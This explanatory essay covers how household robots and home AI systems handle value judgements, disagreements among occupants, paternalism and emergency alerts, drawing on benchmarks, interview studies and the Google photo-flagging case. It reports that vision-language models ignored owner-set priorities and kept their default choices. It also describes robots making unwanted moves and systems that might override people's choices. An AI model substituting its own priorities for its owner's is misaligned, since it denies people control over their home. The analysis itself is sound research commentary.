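A more serious problem arises when the system doesn't notice that there is anything to ask. It calculates the value of a question from the possibilities it has considered. If it has never thought of the visiting grandson, all its explanations assume that the woman likes a dark hall, so it predicts the same answer every time and gives the question no value. Similarly, a robot that has classified the letters as waste paper can be 99.99 per cent sure that the owner wants waste paper recycled. That probability may even be well calibrated, since nearly everything the robot classifies as waste paper is waste.

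The "none of the above" option in Yuan and colleagues' work helps a little. It lets the robot detect when none of its planned movements fits any intention it can generate. But the robot still has to generate the intention, and "recycle the waste paper" fits "clear the storage room" well.

Language models are less likely to miss a relevant reason because their training text describes so many grandsons and old letters. But that text can't supply facts particular to a household, such as a code that someone wrote on the back of an envelope. Horvitz's preference for doing less is the only part of the method that protects against reasons the system has not considered. For example, if a robot leaves the waste paper by the door until the owner has walked past it, the owner can take back an envelope even if the robot has no information about why it matters.

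## How well do current systems judge household situations?

In the REVOIR tests, each simulated user had a written list of preferences, so the researchers could check the finished breakfast against it. The storage room example has no such list, because sensible people could disagree about what the robot should do with the letters. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built a large test from situations of this kind in *Robot Values*. In one scene, a robot finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crouching against the wall in tears. It can mop the floor before somebody slips or try to comfort her. In another, a robot is clearing a storage area for new shelves, moving boxes into bins for donation or disposal, and finds a woman absorbed in a box of personal mementos.

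### Building the scenes

Han and colleagues generated the scenes with language models and an image generator, because recording thousands of real homes would be impractical and intrusive. They worked in six steps:

1. They drew a person from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and combined that person's age, household, health and work with one of ten rooms and one of five times of day.
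2. A language model wrote a scene in which a robot doing a chore has to choose what to do next.
3. A model proposed 17 possible actions, each serving a different value, such as dignity, efficiency or privacy.
4. For each action, a model wrote a first-person reaction for everyone affected. From these reactions, a model then inferred the value that the action served above all, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence".
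5. A model sorted these descriptions into ten norms for household robots: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, obeying social rules, following the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner's interests.
6. An image generator drew the scene as the robot's camera would see it.

The reactions matter because the same action can serve different values. Turning off a light may save energy or help a baby fall asleep. But the reactions are a language model's predictions of how people would feel, for example a 53-year-old woman in Libya who lives with her parents-in-law.

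Automatic filters removed implausible or inconsistent scenes, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images. Of 16,000 scenes, 8,707 were kept, containing 59,612 actions, or about seven per scene. Two of the researchers also checked 100 of the written scenes, and the filter's overall decisions to accept or reject a scene had an F1 score of 0.68 against theirs, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

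### What the models chose by default

Han and colleagues tested the scenes on ten vision-language models that robotics researchers use. They gave each model the picture, a short description of the situation and the list of actions, and asked it to choose the most appropriate action. They ran each scene five times with the actions in a different order, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

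To turn these choices into a ranking of norms, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Suppose that the robot in the storage area can wait until the woman has finished (accommodation), carry on with other boxes (efficiency) or turn its camera away (privacy). If the model chooses to wait, accommodation wins a match against efficiency and another against privacy. The method then gives each norm *i* a strength *w*ᵢ that best explains all the results, where the probability that norm *i* beats norm *j* is

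*w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, for example, safety would beat privacy three times in four. Safety actions are more than three times as common as privacy actions in the data, but this does not by itself raise safety's rank, because if a model chose at random, each norm would win about as many matches against any other norm as it lost.

Safety and accommodation ranked high across the models, while privacy and the security of sensitive information ranked low in most of them.

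These rankings show which values the models tend to favour, but they can't show that a model judged badly. Han and colleagues told the scene generator to avoid situations with one obviously correct response, so neither mopping the hallway nor comforting the woman is a mistake. They find the low ranking of privacy worrying because other studies have found that privacy concerns affect people's willingness to use household robots. But privacy may rank low partly because the generator had to propose an action for it in every scene, even where privacy was hardly at stake. If nobody minds being seen, a model may be right to choose something other than turning the camera away.

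### What people would choose

We can't tell whether a model's leaning is a fault without knowing what people prefer in the same scenes. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) collected such judgements in *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*. In an online survey, they asked Chinese and American participants which action a domestic robot should take in various scenarios, to study which norms people put first when they can't satisfy all of them.

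Han and colleagues took their ten norms from this work, but they invented the residents and didn't ask real people to choose among the actions. Their results can't show whether the models value privacy less than the people who would live with the robots do. A fair comparison would give the same scenes to models and to people from several countries. If people in two countries ranked the norms differently, a robot with one default ranking would suit one country better than the other.

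A survey answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who puts safety first when imagining a robot in a stranger's hallway may find the same robot unbearable when it interrupts every argument to move a rug. An average also can't show what a particular household wants, as with the parents who kept their son's Lego car on the desk for six years.

### When someone says which value comes first

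Han and colleagues could mark a model's answers right or wrong once they told it which value to prioritise. If they told it to put privacy first, any action labelled with privacy counted as correct. They then compared cases where the requested value matched the model's default choice with cases where it conflicted.

| Situation | Correct choices across the ten models |
|---|---|
| The requested value matches the model's default | 65.3 to 79.7 per cent |
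| The model has no clear default | 26.0 to 36.0 per cent |
| The requested value conflicts with the default | 13.4 to 24.6 per cent |
| It conflicts, but the model recognises which value the action serves | 15.9 to 29.3 per cent |
| It conflicts, and the instruction describes the value in detail | 15.9 to 31.2 per cent |

In the cases of conflict, six of the ten models scored below the roughly 20 per cent that random choice would give. A model can score this low by ignoring the instruction and repeating its default action, which is always wrong in these cases. The same behaviour would be right in every matching case, so the high scores there are poor evidence that the models were following the instruction.

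The models may have failed because they couldn't tell which action served which value. To check this, Han and colleagues separately asked each model to name the value an action served. The models did better on actions whose value they named correctly, but they still chose wrongly at least seven times in ten. More precise instructions also helped a little. The true improvement may be larger than measured, since a detailed description such as "protecting a labeled-allergy-sensitive item" probably fits fewer actions than "safety", which makes a lucky guess less likely.

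This part of the test mainly measures whether the robot follows instructions, because the person has already made the hardest value judgement by deciding what comes first. The result still matters, because setting a priority is useful only if the robot applies it. If a robot is told "her privacy matters more than finishing today" and carries on with the boxes, it is replacing the owner's priority with its own, even if it can correctly explain which action would have protected her privacy.

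Some of the apparent disobedience may come from the labels. Asking the woman whether she wants to keep the mementos could count as consideration, accommodation or deference to the owner. If a model was instructed to be considerate and chose to ask her, it would be marked wrong if the labelling model had labelled that as accommodation. Han and colleagues report very high agreement in human checks of the detailed value descriptions, but they describe no human checks of how those descriptions were sorted into the ten norms.

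### What training changed

Han and colleagues then trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70 per cent of their data and tested it on scenes left out of the training data. Its accuracy in cases of conflict rose from 17.96 to 77.80 per cent. A model with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can therefore learn to set aside its default when someone asks it to.

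It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond the test. The new scenes came from the same generators and had the same kind of labels, so the model may have partly learned how those generators use words like "loyalty". Training produced much smaller gains on other tasks. On a separate set of questions, where the model had to choose the response that expressed a given value, accuracy rose from 47.98 to 53.50 per cent. On survey statements, a measure of how far its answers moved in the requested direction rose from 0.215 to 0.281.

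The untrained models' scores are also weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Most of the ten have between two and eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini because they wanted to study models suited to robots. They also considered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's model for robots, but running it on more than 8,000 images would have cost too much and exceeded its usage limits. A larger model might follow a change of priorities much more reliably, which could be tested on the same scenes.

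A larger model would still face an easier task here than in most homes. The instructions to the scene generator ruled out dilemmas that are hard only because of private memories, long backstories or unseen preferences. In the storage scene, the model can even read in the written description that the woman is looking at personal mementos. In the case of the letters, nobody is there to look at the mementos, so much of the difficulty is recognising that a dusty box behind a lamp contains them. The test therefore measures how models choose between values that are visible in the scene, not how well they notice a value that has left no visible sign in the room.

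### Rules written from examples

An owner can give a robot a temporary rule, such as "put privacy first", and a manufacturer can give it a permanent set of written rules, known as a constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, studied how to write and test such rules. Semantic safety concerns dangers that depend on what things are and how people use them. For example, a robot arm that puts a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks can cause harm even if it doesn't hit anyone.

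Sermanet and colleagues have AI models start from undesirable situations, write rules that would prevent them, and summarise those rules into a constitution. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, by contrast, were a few abstract principles written by hand. The researchers test the constitution on ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions, some with images. An automatic process can also amend the rules, including by varying situations to find difficult cases. The researchers report that amending can bring a model's answers closer to the desired ones, whether people or machines wrote the original constitution, and that it tends to make the rules more general.

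Deriving rules from examples makes them more likely to cover dangers that nobody would otherwise think of. Making the rules more general extends them to new cases, but often leaves more for the robot to judge. It can follow "don't store bleach with drinks" if it recognises bleach and drinks, but to follow "don't discard anything of sentimental value", it has to judge what has sentimental value, which is the judgement that worries the owner of the letters.

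A good score on safety questions is also weak evidence of how a model handles value conflicts. Most people would agree about the bleach, whereas Han and colleagues chose scenes on which people could disagree. Their results also suggest that a model that can state a value may still not act on it, so a manufacturer would need to test whether the robot follows its constitution in situations where its default choice would be different.

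### Help that nobody asked for

A robot that acts unprompted has to decide what would be helpful as well as how to do it. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measure whether such a robot helps by comparing a day with the robot to the same day without it. The robot's contribution is

Δ*V* − Δ*C*,

where Δ*V* is the change in the value of everything the person gets done and Δ*C* is the change in the effort it takes.

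In practice, they measured the effort by counting moves in a simulation of three households over several weeks. The robot could move objects, for example by carrying a cereal bowl to the table before breakfast. If its move was not what the resident was about to do with that object, a language model called gpt-4o-mini played the resident and decided whether to leave the object, put it back or carry it to where it was needed. The researchers then counted:

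- *skipped moves*, which the resident no longer had to make because the robot had already made them
- *undone moves*, which the resident made only to put something back
- *corrected moves*, which the resident had planned anyway but now had to start from the wrong place, for example after searching for the bowl.

Net moves saved is the number of moves the robot spares the resident minus the number the resident has to undo, as a percentage of the moves the resident would have made alone. If a resident would normally make 50 moves, and the robot makes 15 of them correctly but also moves six other things that the resident puts back, the robot has saved (15 − 6)/50 = 18 per cent.

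Patel and Chernova compared their system, GAP, with two earlier systems, gpt-4o-mini acting as the robot, and an "oracle" that knew the resident's next move. As an alternative to the language-model resident, they used a scripted one that kept to its routine and fetched each object from wherever the robot had left it.

| Robot | Net moves saved, language-model resident | Corrected moves, language-model resident | Net moves saved, scripted resident |
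|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |

When gpt-4o-mini controlled the robot, the resident simulated by a language model had to make about 275 moves for every 100 it would have made alone, but the same kind of robot saved the scripted resident nearly 20 per cent of its moves. Whether the robot seems helpful or obstructive therefore depends heavily on how the simulated resident reacts, and Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check this.

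Even GAP made many unwelcome moves. Its moves counted as correct 62 per cent of the time when it tried to help with something the language-model resident was already doing, and 53 per cent of the time when it prepared for a later activity. The rest included moves that the resident undid and moves that the resident had to correct.

A real resident might undo more than the simulated one, which was instructed to put an object back only if leaving it would do harm, as with raw meat in a cupboard, or if there was no foreseeable use for it. Real people also put things back out of preference, such as a guitar they like by the window. But they may tolerate a misplaced mug that a language model would return to its shelf.

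GAP acts on any guess with a confidence score above 0.1, because that setting saved the most moves. If the scores were true probabilities, the formula for the action threshold would justify this only when a wanted move does nine times as much good as an unwanted one does harm. GAP's actual success rate was well above 10 per cent, so the scores are not true probabilities. Still, it would be reckless to use a setting that works for cereal bowls on a box of letters. Taking the letters back out of a bin counts as one extra move, the same as taking a mug off the wrong shelf, so the number of moves doesn't reflect the difference in risk.

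### Why good predictions can lead to bad help

The earlier systems scored well when their designers tested them on recordings of people living without a robot. They did much worse with the language-model resident. STREAK's F1 score, which combines the share of its moves that were wanted with the share of wanted moves it made, fell from 0.677 to 0.002. SLaTe-PRO's fell from 0.634 to 0.216.

Unlike a recording, a home changes when the robot makes a mistake. If the robot puts the bowl in the wrong place, it faces an unfamiliar kitchen a minute later and is more likely to make another mistake. Patel and Chernova describe this with a simple model in which the robot starts with an error rate ε₀ and each error raises the rate by *k*. After (1 − ε₀)/*k* errors, it gets everything wrong. A robot that starts at 10 per cent, with each error adding one percentage point, would reach that point after 90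 errors, or about 235 moves on average. The model is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out tidying up and learning, but it shows how errors can compound even when the starting rate is respectable.

The robot's own actions also get into the data it learns from. A system that has automated the hall light can mistake its own switching for the woman's habit. Patel and Chernova tried leaving the robot actions that the resident rejected out of the training data, but this made performance worse. With the scripted resident, net moves saved fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suspect that the training data then resembled the real home even less, since a home with a robot in it contains the results of the robot's mistakes. GAP does better partly because it records rejected moves and avoids repeating them.

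These experiments show how well a robot anticipates routines and recovers from its mistakes, but much less about how well it makes value judgements. The residents' goals were fixed in advance, so Δ*V* was close to zero by design, and every ordinary move counted as the same amount of effort. If a man enjoys laying the table for his wife, the experiments would still count it as work the robot could usefully take over.

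### Guessing from earlier requests

PARAssist, the robot system that learns which kinds of task a user prefers to hand over, starts from a request but has to work out what it means. Aliasghari and Nejat tested it on videos of a user doing household tasks in three scenarios. The user asked for help with reaching high in one scenario, bending down in another, and lifting heavy things in the third. Each scenario included eight clear requests and ended with the user at the washing machine, saying "help me with the laundry".

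The researchers ran each scenario ten times and judged the robot's two best suggestions themselves. At least one suggestion fitted both the user's pattern and the laundry in nine of ten trials for reaching, and in all ten for bending and for lifting. When the AI model did less reasoning, the result fell to eight for reaching and seven for lifting, and stayed at ten for bending. But it made its suggestions in a little over 20 seconds, instead of about a minute.

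The model of the user's preferences mattered. Without it, in seven of ten trials neither of the two best suggestions involved reaching high, and in six neither involved heavy lifting. The success with bending is less impressive, because a sock was lying in plain view on the floor and almost anyone would have suggested picking it up.

The trials show that the system can find a consistent pattern in a few requests and apply it to a vague one, but not that it understands what a person wants, because the scenarios contained a clear pattern and the researchers counted a suggestion as right if it fitted that pattern. In a separate trial with a physical robot at a university reception desk, members of the research group played the receptionist, the students and an instructor. Aliasghari and Nejat leave it to future studies to compare the robot's suggestions with what users actually meant. The system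 still checks with the user by presenting its best guesses as questions.

### Mistakes in real homes

Products in real homes face conditions that none of these simulations include, such as a television playing in the background or a dog in front of the camera. Diaz (2026) reported in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (30 October) that Gemini for Home had been struggling and that Google was releasing a large update to help. Reports like this are evidence that a product has been unreliable, but they don't give an error rate or distinguish factual errors from misjudgements of what someone wanted.

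A better camera may stop the floodlight from coming on for a cat instead of a raccoon, but it won't help a system decide whether to turn off the hall lamp that a parent left on for a teenager. Factual mistakes can also lead to mistaken value judgements. Google's captions sometimes leave out familiar people's names, so a system that relied on the captions might conclude that a child had spent the afternoon with strangers and decide that a parent ought to know.

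Amazon and Google could learn more by counting how often people reverse an automatic action within a few minutes, much as Patel and Chernova count undone moves. Comparing the reversals for lights, heating and locks would show where the guesses go wrong most often. The count would miss people who put up with a dark hallway because correcting the system is too much trouble. It would also miss cases where the system should have acted but didn't, such as a warning it never sent.

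## What should the system do when people in the home disagree or someone may be in danger?

Counting how often people reverse an automatic action works badly when several people share a home. If a woman turns up the water heater and her husband turns it down again, each has reversed the other's choice, and no guess by the system could have satisfied both.

### Who the system learns from

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, describe a dispute over the water heater in one of the 21 Taiwanese families they interviewed. Brandon, an engineer, capped it at 42 degrees Celsius because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix in cold. In winter his wife, Ashley, raised it to 50. He would find his shower too hot and turn it back down, and she sometimes noticed only after she had undressed. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature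 before each shower.

A heater that learned from its own settings would record 42 degrees with brief exceptions, and might treat 42 degrees as the family's preference. It could instead recognise who was about to shower and set the temperature that person prefers, though this would require a sensor near the bathroom. Brandon would still object to the waste, whoever was in the shower, so the system would have to judge how much say he has over Ashley's hot water.

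Whoever sets up the system has an advantage in such disputes. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) summarises research by Geeng and Roesner on smart-home "drivers", usually men, who control the other occupants' access to the devices. In the Taiwanese families, fathers more often configured the technology, mothers more often adjusted it to changing conditions, and children negotiated with little power. Ten fathers had put the air conditioning in a child's bedroom on a schedule. Brandon set up an automatic switch-off for his daughter's room, but she fell asleep at a different time every night, so Ashley had to start it by hand. In another family, a girl began to cry within five minutes of the air conditioning stopping.

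The system therefore receives the father's wishes as a clear instruction, but it learns what the mother knows about the child only through scattered corrections, if at all. One visiting grandmother preferred physical switches and turned the air conditioner off by hand. Sometimes the family found out only when the schedule failed to start and the room got hot.

A paid carer usually has even less control. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies and cleaners. Some feared that employers would use a camera's crying detection to measure how quickly they reached the child, although they had no control over its alerts. One described a camera turning towards her while she was holding a crying baby. She had also found a previous worker's name stored in the household's devices, and wondered what the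 devices would keep about her. The researchers did not interview employers or inspect the devices, so these are the workers' own accounts. Some workers valued the cameras, for example as evidence when a child remembered an incident differently. Several asked for an explanation of what the cameras monitored, a say in how employers used the footage, and deletion of their data when they left.

It is harder to decide how much say children should have, because parents have legitimate authority over them. Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, studied six families at a museum workshop about Haru, a tabletop robot. Parents and children first answered questions about the robot separately, then had to agree on joint answers. Their separate answers matched about half the time. The joint answers were mostly close to the parents', especially in scenarios set in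 a child's bedroom. Children had said yes to the robot more often than their parents had, so the parents' influence mostly reduced what the robot was allowed to do.

One question was whether Haru could tell a girl's parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra cookie. One daughter said yes, but her mother said no because she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter, and they agreed that Haru shouldn't tell. Another mother said the cookie was the child's own business. A robot that assumed parents want to know everything about their children would have misjudged both mothers.

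Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Snitches Get Unplugged*, call adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots "relationally situated", which suggests that the concerns depend on who would learn something as well as on what it is. A girl may not mind if her brother knows where she was on Saturday, but mind very much if her father does. A permission to share information "with the family" doesn't capture that difference. But Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023), in *What should a robot disclose about me?*, point out that a robot that mediates between people may face situations where telling one person something private about another appears necessary.

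No single person's claim should win on every question. The account holder has the best claim over the device, such as where it stands and when to unplug it, but buying a speaker doesn't entitle anyone to know what a guest said near it. Everyone affected by the heat, light and noise in the home should have a say in them, whether or not they have an account. People should normally have the strongest claim over information about themselves, with more allowance for parents when a child is small. The vision-language models that Han and colleagues tested gave privacy a low weight by default, which is most worrying for occupants who can't change the settings.

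When the system knows that two people disagree, it usually doesn't need to choose between them. Hong and colleagues recommend keeping such differences visible and open to revision. The heater could show that one person wants 42 degrees and another wants 50 in winter, so that the couple can discuss it before one of them gets a cold shower. In the storage room, if the owner wants the letters gone and the sister has asked for them, the robot can put the box aside and tell the owner about her request. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) recommends that vulnerable occupants should also have ways to raise concerns and reach shared controls, and that designers should limit how sensor data is used to evaluate people. These measures cause little inconvenience when the dispute can wait, but sometimes it can't, and the system has to act on one person's wishes against another's.

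### Letting the stakeholders argue

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a system that settles such conflicts by formal argumentation. It represents each person or body with an interest in the decision by a set of norms, builds arguments from those norms, and calculates which arguments can be accepted together.

In their example, a house with indoor cameras detects signs that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and the police. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and they produce five arguments:

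- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and once they know, it should not alert the police.
- B, from the legal system: a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the house should alert the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the teenager: if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, nobody can infer that smoking it is illegal.
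- E, from the system's observations: the teenager is smoking for recreation.

Two arguments attack each other if their conclusions conflict, as B does with both A and C. An argument can also attack a step in another's reasoning, as D attacks B's step from smoking to illegality and E attacks D's assumption of a medical purpose. A set of arguments can stand together if none of them attacks another and the set answers every attack from outside. The system looks for sets that it can't enlarge without breaking these conditions.

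Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. The two possible sets are then {B, E}, which means calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which means leaving the matter to the parents.

The system chooses between the two sets by comparing the values each promotes. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. The first set promotes legality and health, while the second promotes every value except legality. Under their "democratic principle", one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. Because there is a single ranking, only the highest value in each set matters. Legality outranks everything in the second set, so the system calls the police, even though the second set promotes more values.

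The alternative, the elitist principle, compares the lowest values in each set. Both sets include health, which ranks last, so they tie. If the designers keep the democratic principle but rank responsibility above legality, the parents win.

The ranking determines the outcome of the disagreement, which the calculation only organises. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply relevant values and priorities in future, and suggest that users could set the ranking themselves where a system isn't critical. If the parents set it, they decide the outcome of their dispute with the teenager in advance.

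For a system with little information, argument E matters even more than the ranking of the values. Without E, the teenager's argument D would defeat B, and the house would not call the police however the values were ranked. But a camera can't easily distinguish medical from recreational smoking. The legal argument may also be weaker in practice, since many legal systems don't oblige private people to report every offence they notice. If the law prohibited the smoking but didn't require a report, argument B would no longer support calling the police.

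The method's main advantage is that it can explain its decisions. The parents could find out that the house called the police because legality ranked first and because it had ruled out a medical purpose, and they could dispute either point. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a three-step strategy for the same architecture. The system first checks whether the relations between the arguments resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the context, so it still needs a ranking for those cases. The example also treats the parents and the teenager as one stakeholder, "the family", and gives guests and carers no norms. Liao and colleagues list fair treatment of all stakeholders as an open problem.

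### A robot that acts for the mother

A simpler approach is to decide in advance whose wishes count. "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface" was the only full entry in a contest for ethical home robots, described in Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021). The robot fetches things in a virtual house where a police officer lives with her teenage daughter, a baby and a dog. The daughter's college-aged boyfriend is often around, and the house contains alcohol, confidential work documents and the mother's handgun.

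Jeeves follows three principles, which its designers list in this order: prevent harm, respect privacy, and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. Five rules follow from them:

1. Only an item's owner can have it delivered, to anyone in the house.
2. The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
3. It delivers no alcohol when the mother is out.
4. The person receiving an item must know how to use it without damaging it.
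5. The robot refuses if someone for whom the item is hazardous is near the person asking.

If the boyfriend asks for a beer, Jeeves refuses unless the mother requests the delivery herself. If the daughter wants the robot to take chocolate to the baby while the dog is in the room, it refuses because chocolate could harm the dog. It delivers the work documents only to the mother.

Liao and colleagues' system compares the stakeholders' reasons each time, whereas Jeeves is set in advance to favour the mother in most conflicts. This makes Jeeves easier to predict and to check on paper. It also needs less information about what people value, though it still needs data on who owns each item, who is in which room and whether the mother is at home.

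The rules leave some cases open. Suppose the boyfriend has brought his own beer and the mother is upstairs. The first rule lets him request the beer because he owns it, and the ban on alcohol doesn't apply while she is at home. But the robot may do only what the mother would accept, so it has to guess what she thinks of his drinking. Or suppose she asks for her own gun during a quarrel. The first rule allows the robot to deliver it, but the second forbids this if the robot considers it hazardous, so the decision depends on how well the robot judges the danger. A home with two parents who disagree would need another rule, because Jeeves acts for only one person.

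### Refused medicine

Jeeves mainly protects people from other people's requests. A system may also have to decide whether to protect someone from their own choices. In the late 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed a prototype called EthEl that reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient has refused it.

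EthEl weighs three duties: to make sure the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm from missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. For each medicine, the overseer enters when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur and for that benefit to be lost. EthEl uses these figures to calculate how the duties change over time. Soon after a missed dose, autonomy outweighs the other two duties and the system leaves the patient alone. Later it reminds the patient, but it never forces anyone to take medicine. If the patient still refuses, it accepts the refusal until the delay could cause harm or the loss of considerable benefit, and then it notifies the overseer.

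Suppose a woman refuses an evening painkiller. Missing it does her no lasting harm, and she may prefer a sore knee to feeling drowsy, so EthEl would accept her refusal. If she refuses a drug that prevents blood clots, the possible harm is much more serious, so EthEl would report the refusal sooner.

Even then, the system doesn't learn why she refused. She may have forgotten that she already took the tablet, in which case another would be dangerous, or her doctor may have changed the prescription by phone that afternoon. Notifying the doctor is a good response because the doctor can find out. It also reveals little, since the doctor already knows about the prescription. Telling her son could reveal that she is ill, which he may not know.

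EthEl can weigh its duties this neatly because a professional has supplied the figures and the choice is narrow. The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general system that, according to Liao and colleagues, uses the judgements of professional ethicists to derive a principle for preferring one action to another. For most choices in a home, a household AI has neither a prescription nor an ethicist's judgement to work from.

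### Protecting people from their own choices

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and those too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

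A household system can sometimes be in the passer-by's position. It may detect gas in a kitchen before the owner can smell it, and the owner would certainly want the valve closed. Interference is also easier to justify when it is brief and the harm it prevents would be permanent. If the system turns off an oven that the owner wanted on, the owner loses a few minutes, but a kitchen fire may destroy the house. People at home are also sometimes less able to look after themselves because they have been drinking, have fallen asleep with a pan on the stove, or are confused after an operation.

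The case against intervening is that the system can detect what a person does, but rarely why. Suppose a man with diabetes takes a piece of cake from the refrigerator at midnight. If he is giving in to temptation, a locked refrigerator might help him. If he takes insulin and his blood sugar has fallen dangerously low, he needs sugar at once, and the lock could kill him. A system that can't tell these situations apart has no safe default, because it can't determine whether locking the refrigerator or leaving it open is the dangerous choice.

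He may also have a reason that no sensor could detect, such as an agreement with his doctor or a decision that he would rather enjoy his last years than extend them. The system could therefore be right about his blood sugar and still misjudge his priorities. Its mistakes would also be worse than a meddling relative's in one respect, because he may not be able to persuade it to open a lock at midnight, as he could a relative.

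Mill's advice to warn people when the danger is uncertain therefore suits a system with little information. "Your sugar may be low" or "the front ring is still on" gives the person a fact they might lack and leaves the choice with them. The system may also be able to reduce the danger without restricting anyone. Hong and colleagues report that a woman in one of the Taiwanese families kept the staircase lights on when her mother-in-law stayed, so that the older woman could move around safely at night.

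Warnings don't protect someone who can't understand them. A man with advanced dementia who walks out in his pyjamas on a freezing night may agree that it is cold and keep walking. While he was still well, he could have given the system standing permission to wake his wife if this happened. That permission would reflect his own earlier judgement, so it is easier to defend than one his children set up later without asking him. It still needs an end date or a review, since people's conditions and marriages change.

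### Why most alarms may be false

When there may be an emergency, the system also has to decide whether to tell someone outside the home. That decision depends on the probability that the emergency is real, which can be much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests.

In an invented example, an emergency happens in a home on 1 evening in 10,000. A detector catches 99 per cent of emergencies and wrongly goes off on 1 per cent of other evenings. In a million evenings, it produces these results:

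| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency (100 evenings) | 99 | 1 |
| No emergency (999,900 evenings) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent. The detector is wrong about only a small share of evenings, but ordinary evenings are so much more common than emergencies that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

A 1 per cent chance may still be enough to justify a call. Under the rule for the action threshold, calling is worthwhile if a needed call does more than 101 times as much good as a needless one does harm (9,999/99 = 101). That may well be true for a single home calling an ambulance for a dying person. But the harm of each false alarm depends on how many other homes are raising them. If a million homes have the detector, they call out about 10,000 ambulances needlessly every evening, and people with heart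 attacks wait longer.

The person's circumstances matter just as much. If the detector belongs to someone who has an emergency on 1 evening in 100, perhaps because of frequent falls, half of its alarms are for real emergencies. That person has a much better reason to want automatic calls than a healthy couple with the same device. For half of the couple's alarms to be real, the manufacturer would have to cut false alarms from 1 evening in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

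### The father whose photographs looked like abuse

In August 2022 the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's report on a San Francisco father named Mark. In February 2021 his toddler had a painful swelling of the genitals, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video consultation. A doctor diagnosed the problem from the photographs and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up. Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to his Google account.

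Google's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material, and within two days Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, because Google was also his mobile provider. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his data. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because his phone number and email no longer worked. Google stood by its decision even after the police cleared him. Hill found a second father, in Texas, with a similar story.

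Google told Hill that people review what its software flags. But a reviewer who sees only the photographs has the same evidence as the software. These photographs did show what the software detected, but they didn't show the nurse's request. A reviewer can correct this kind of mistake only if they can get information the software didn't have.

Two cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of this material in 2021, and some reports lead the police to children who are being abused. But Hill also noted that the national clearinghouse for these reports counted both men's sons among the potential new victims it had identified that year. A company that measured success by such counts would record mistakes like these as rescues.

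A household system with cameras would face this problem daily. Parents bathe their children, change nappies, and inspect rashes. A phone captures these moments only when somebody takes a picture, but a camera in the nursery would record all of them.

### When silence leaves someone without help

Mark's case supports caution, but caution can also leave people in danger. Suppose a woman's partner beats her and checks her phone every night. She can't ask for help and the neighbours hear nothing, but the speaker in the kitchen picks up everything. Most people would think badly of a lodger who listened to this for months and told no one. The privacy of the home is a weak objection here, because it mainly protects the person doing the harm. Intervening wouldn't be paternalistic either, because the system would be stopping one person from hurting another.

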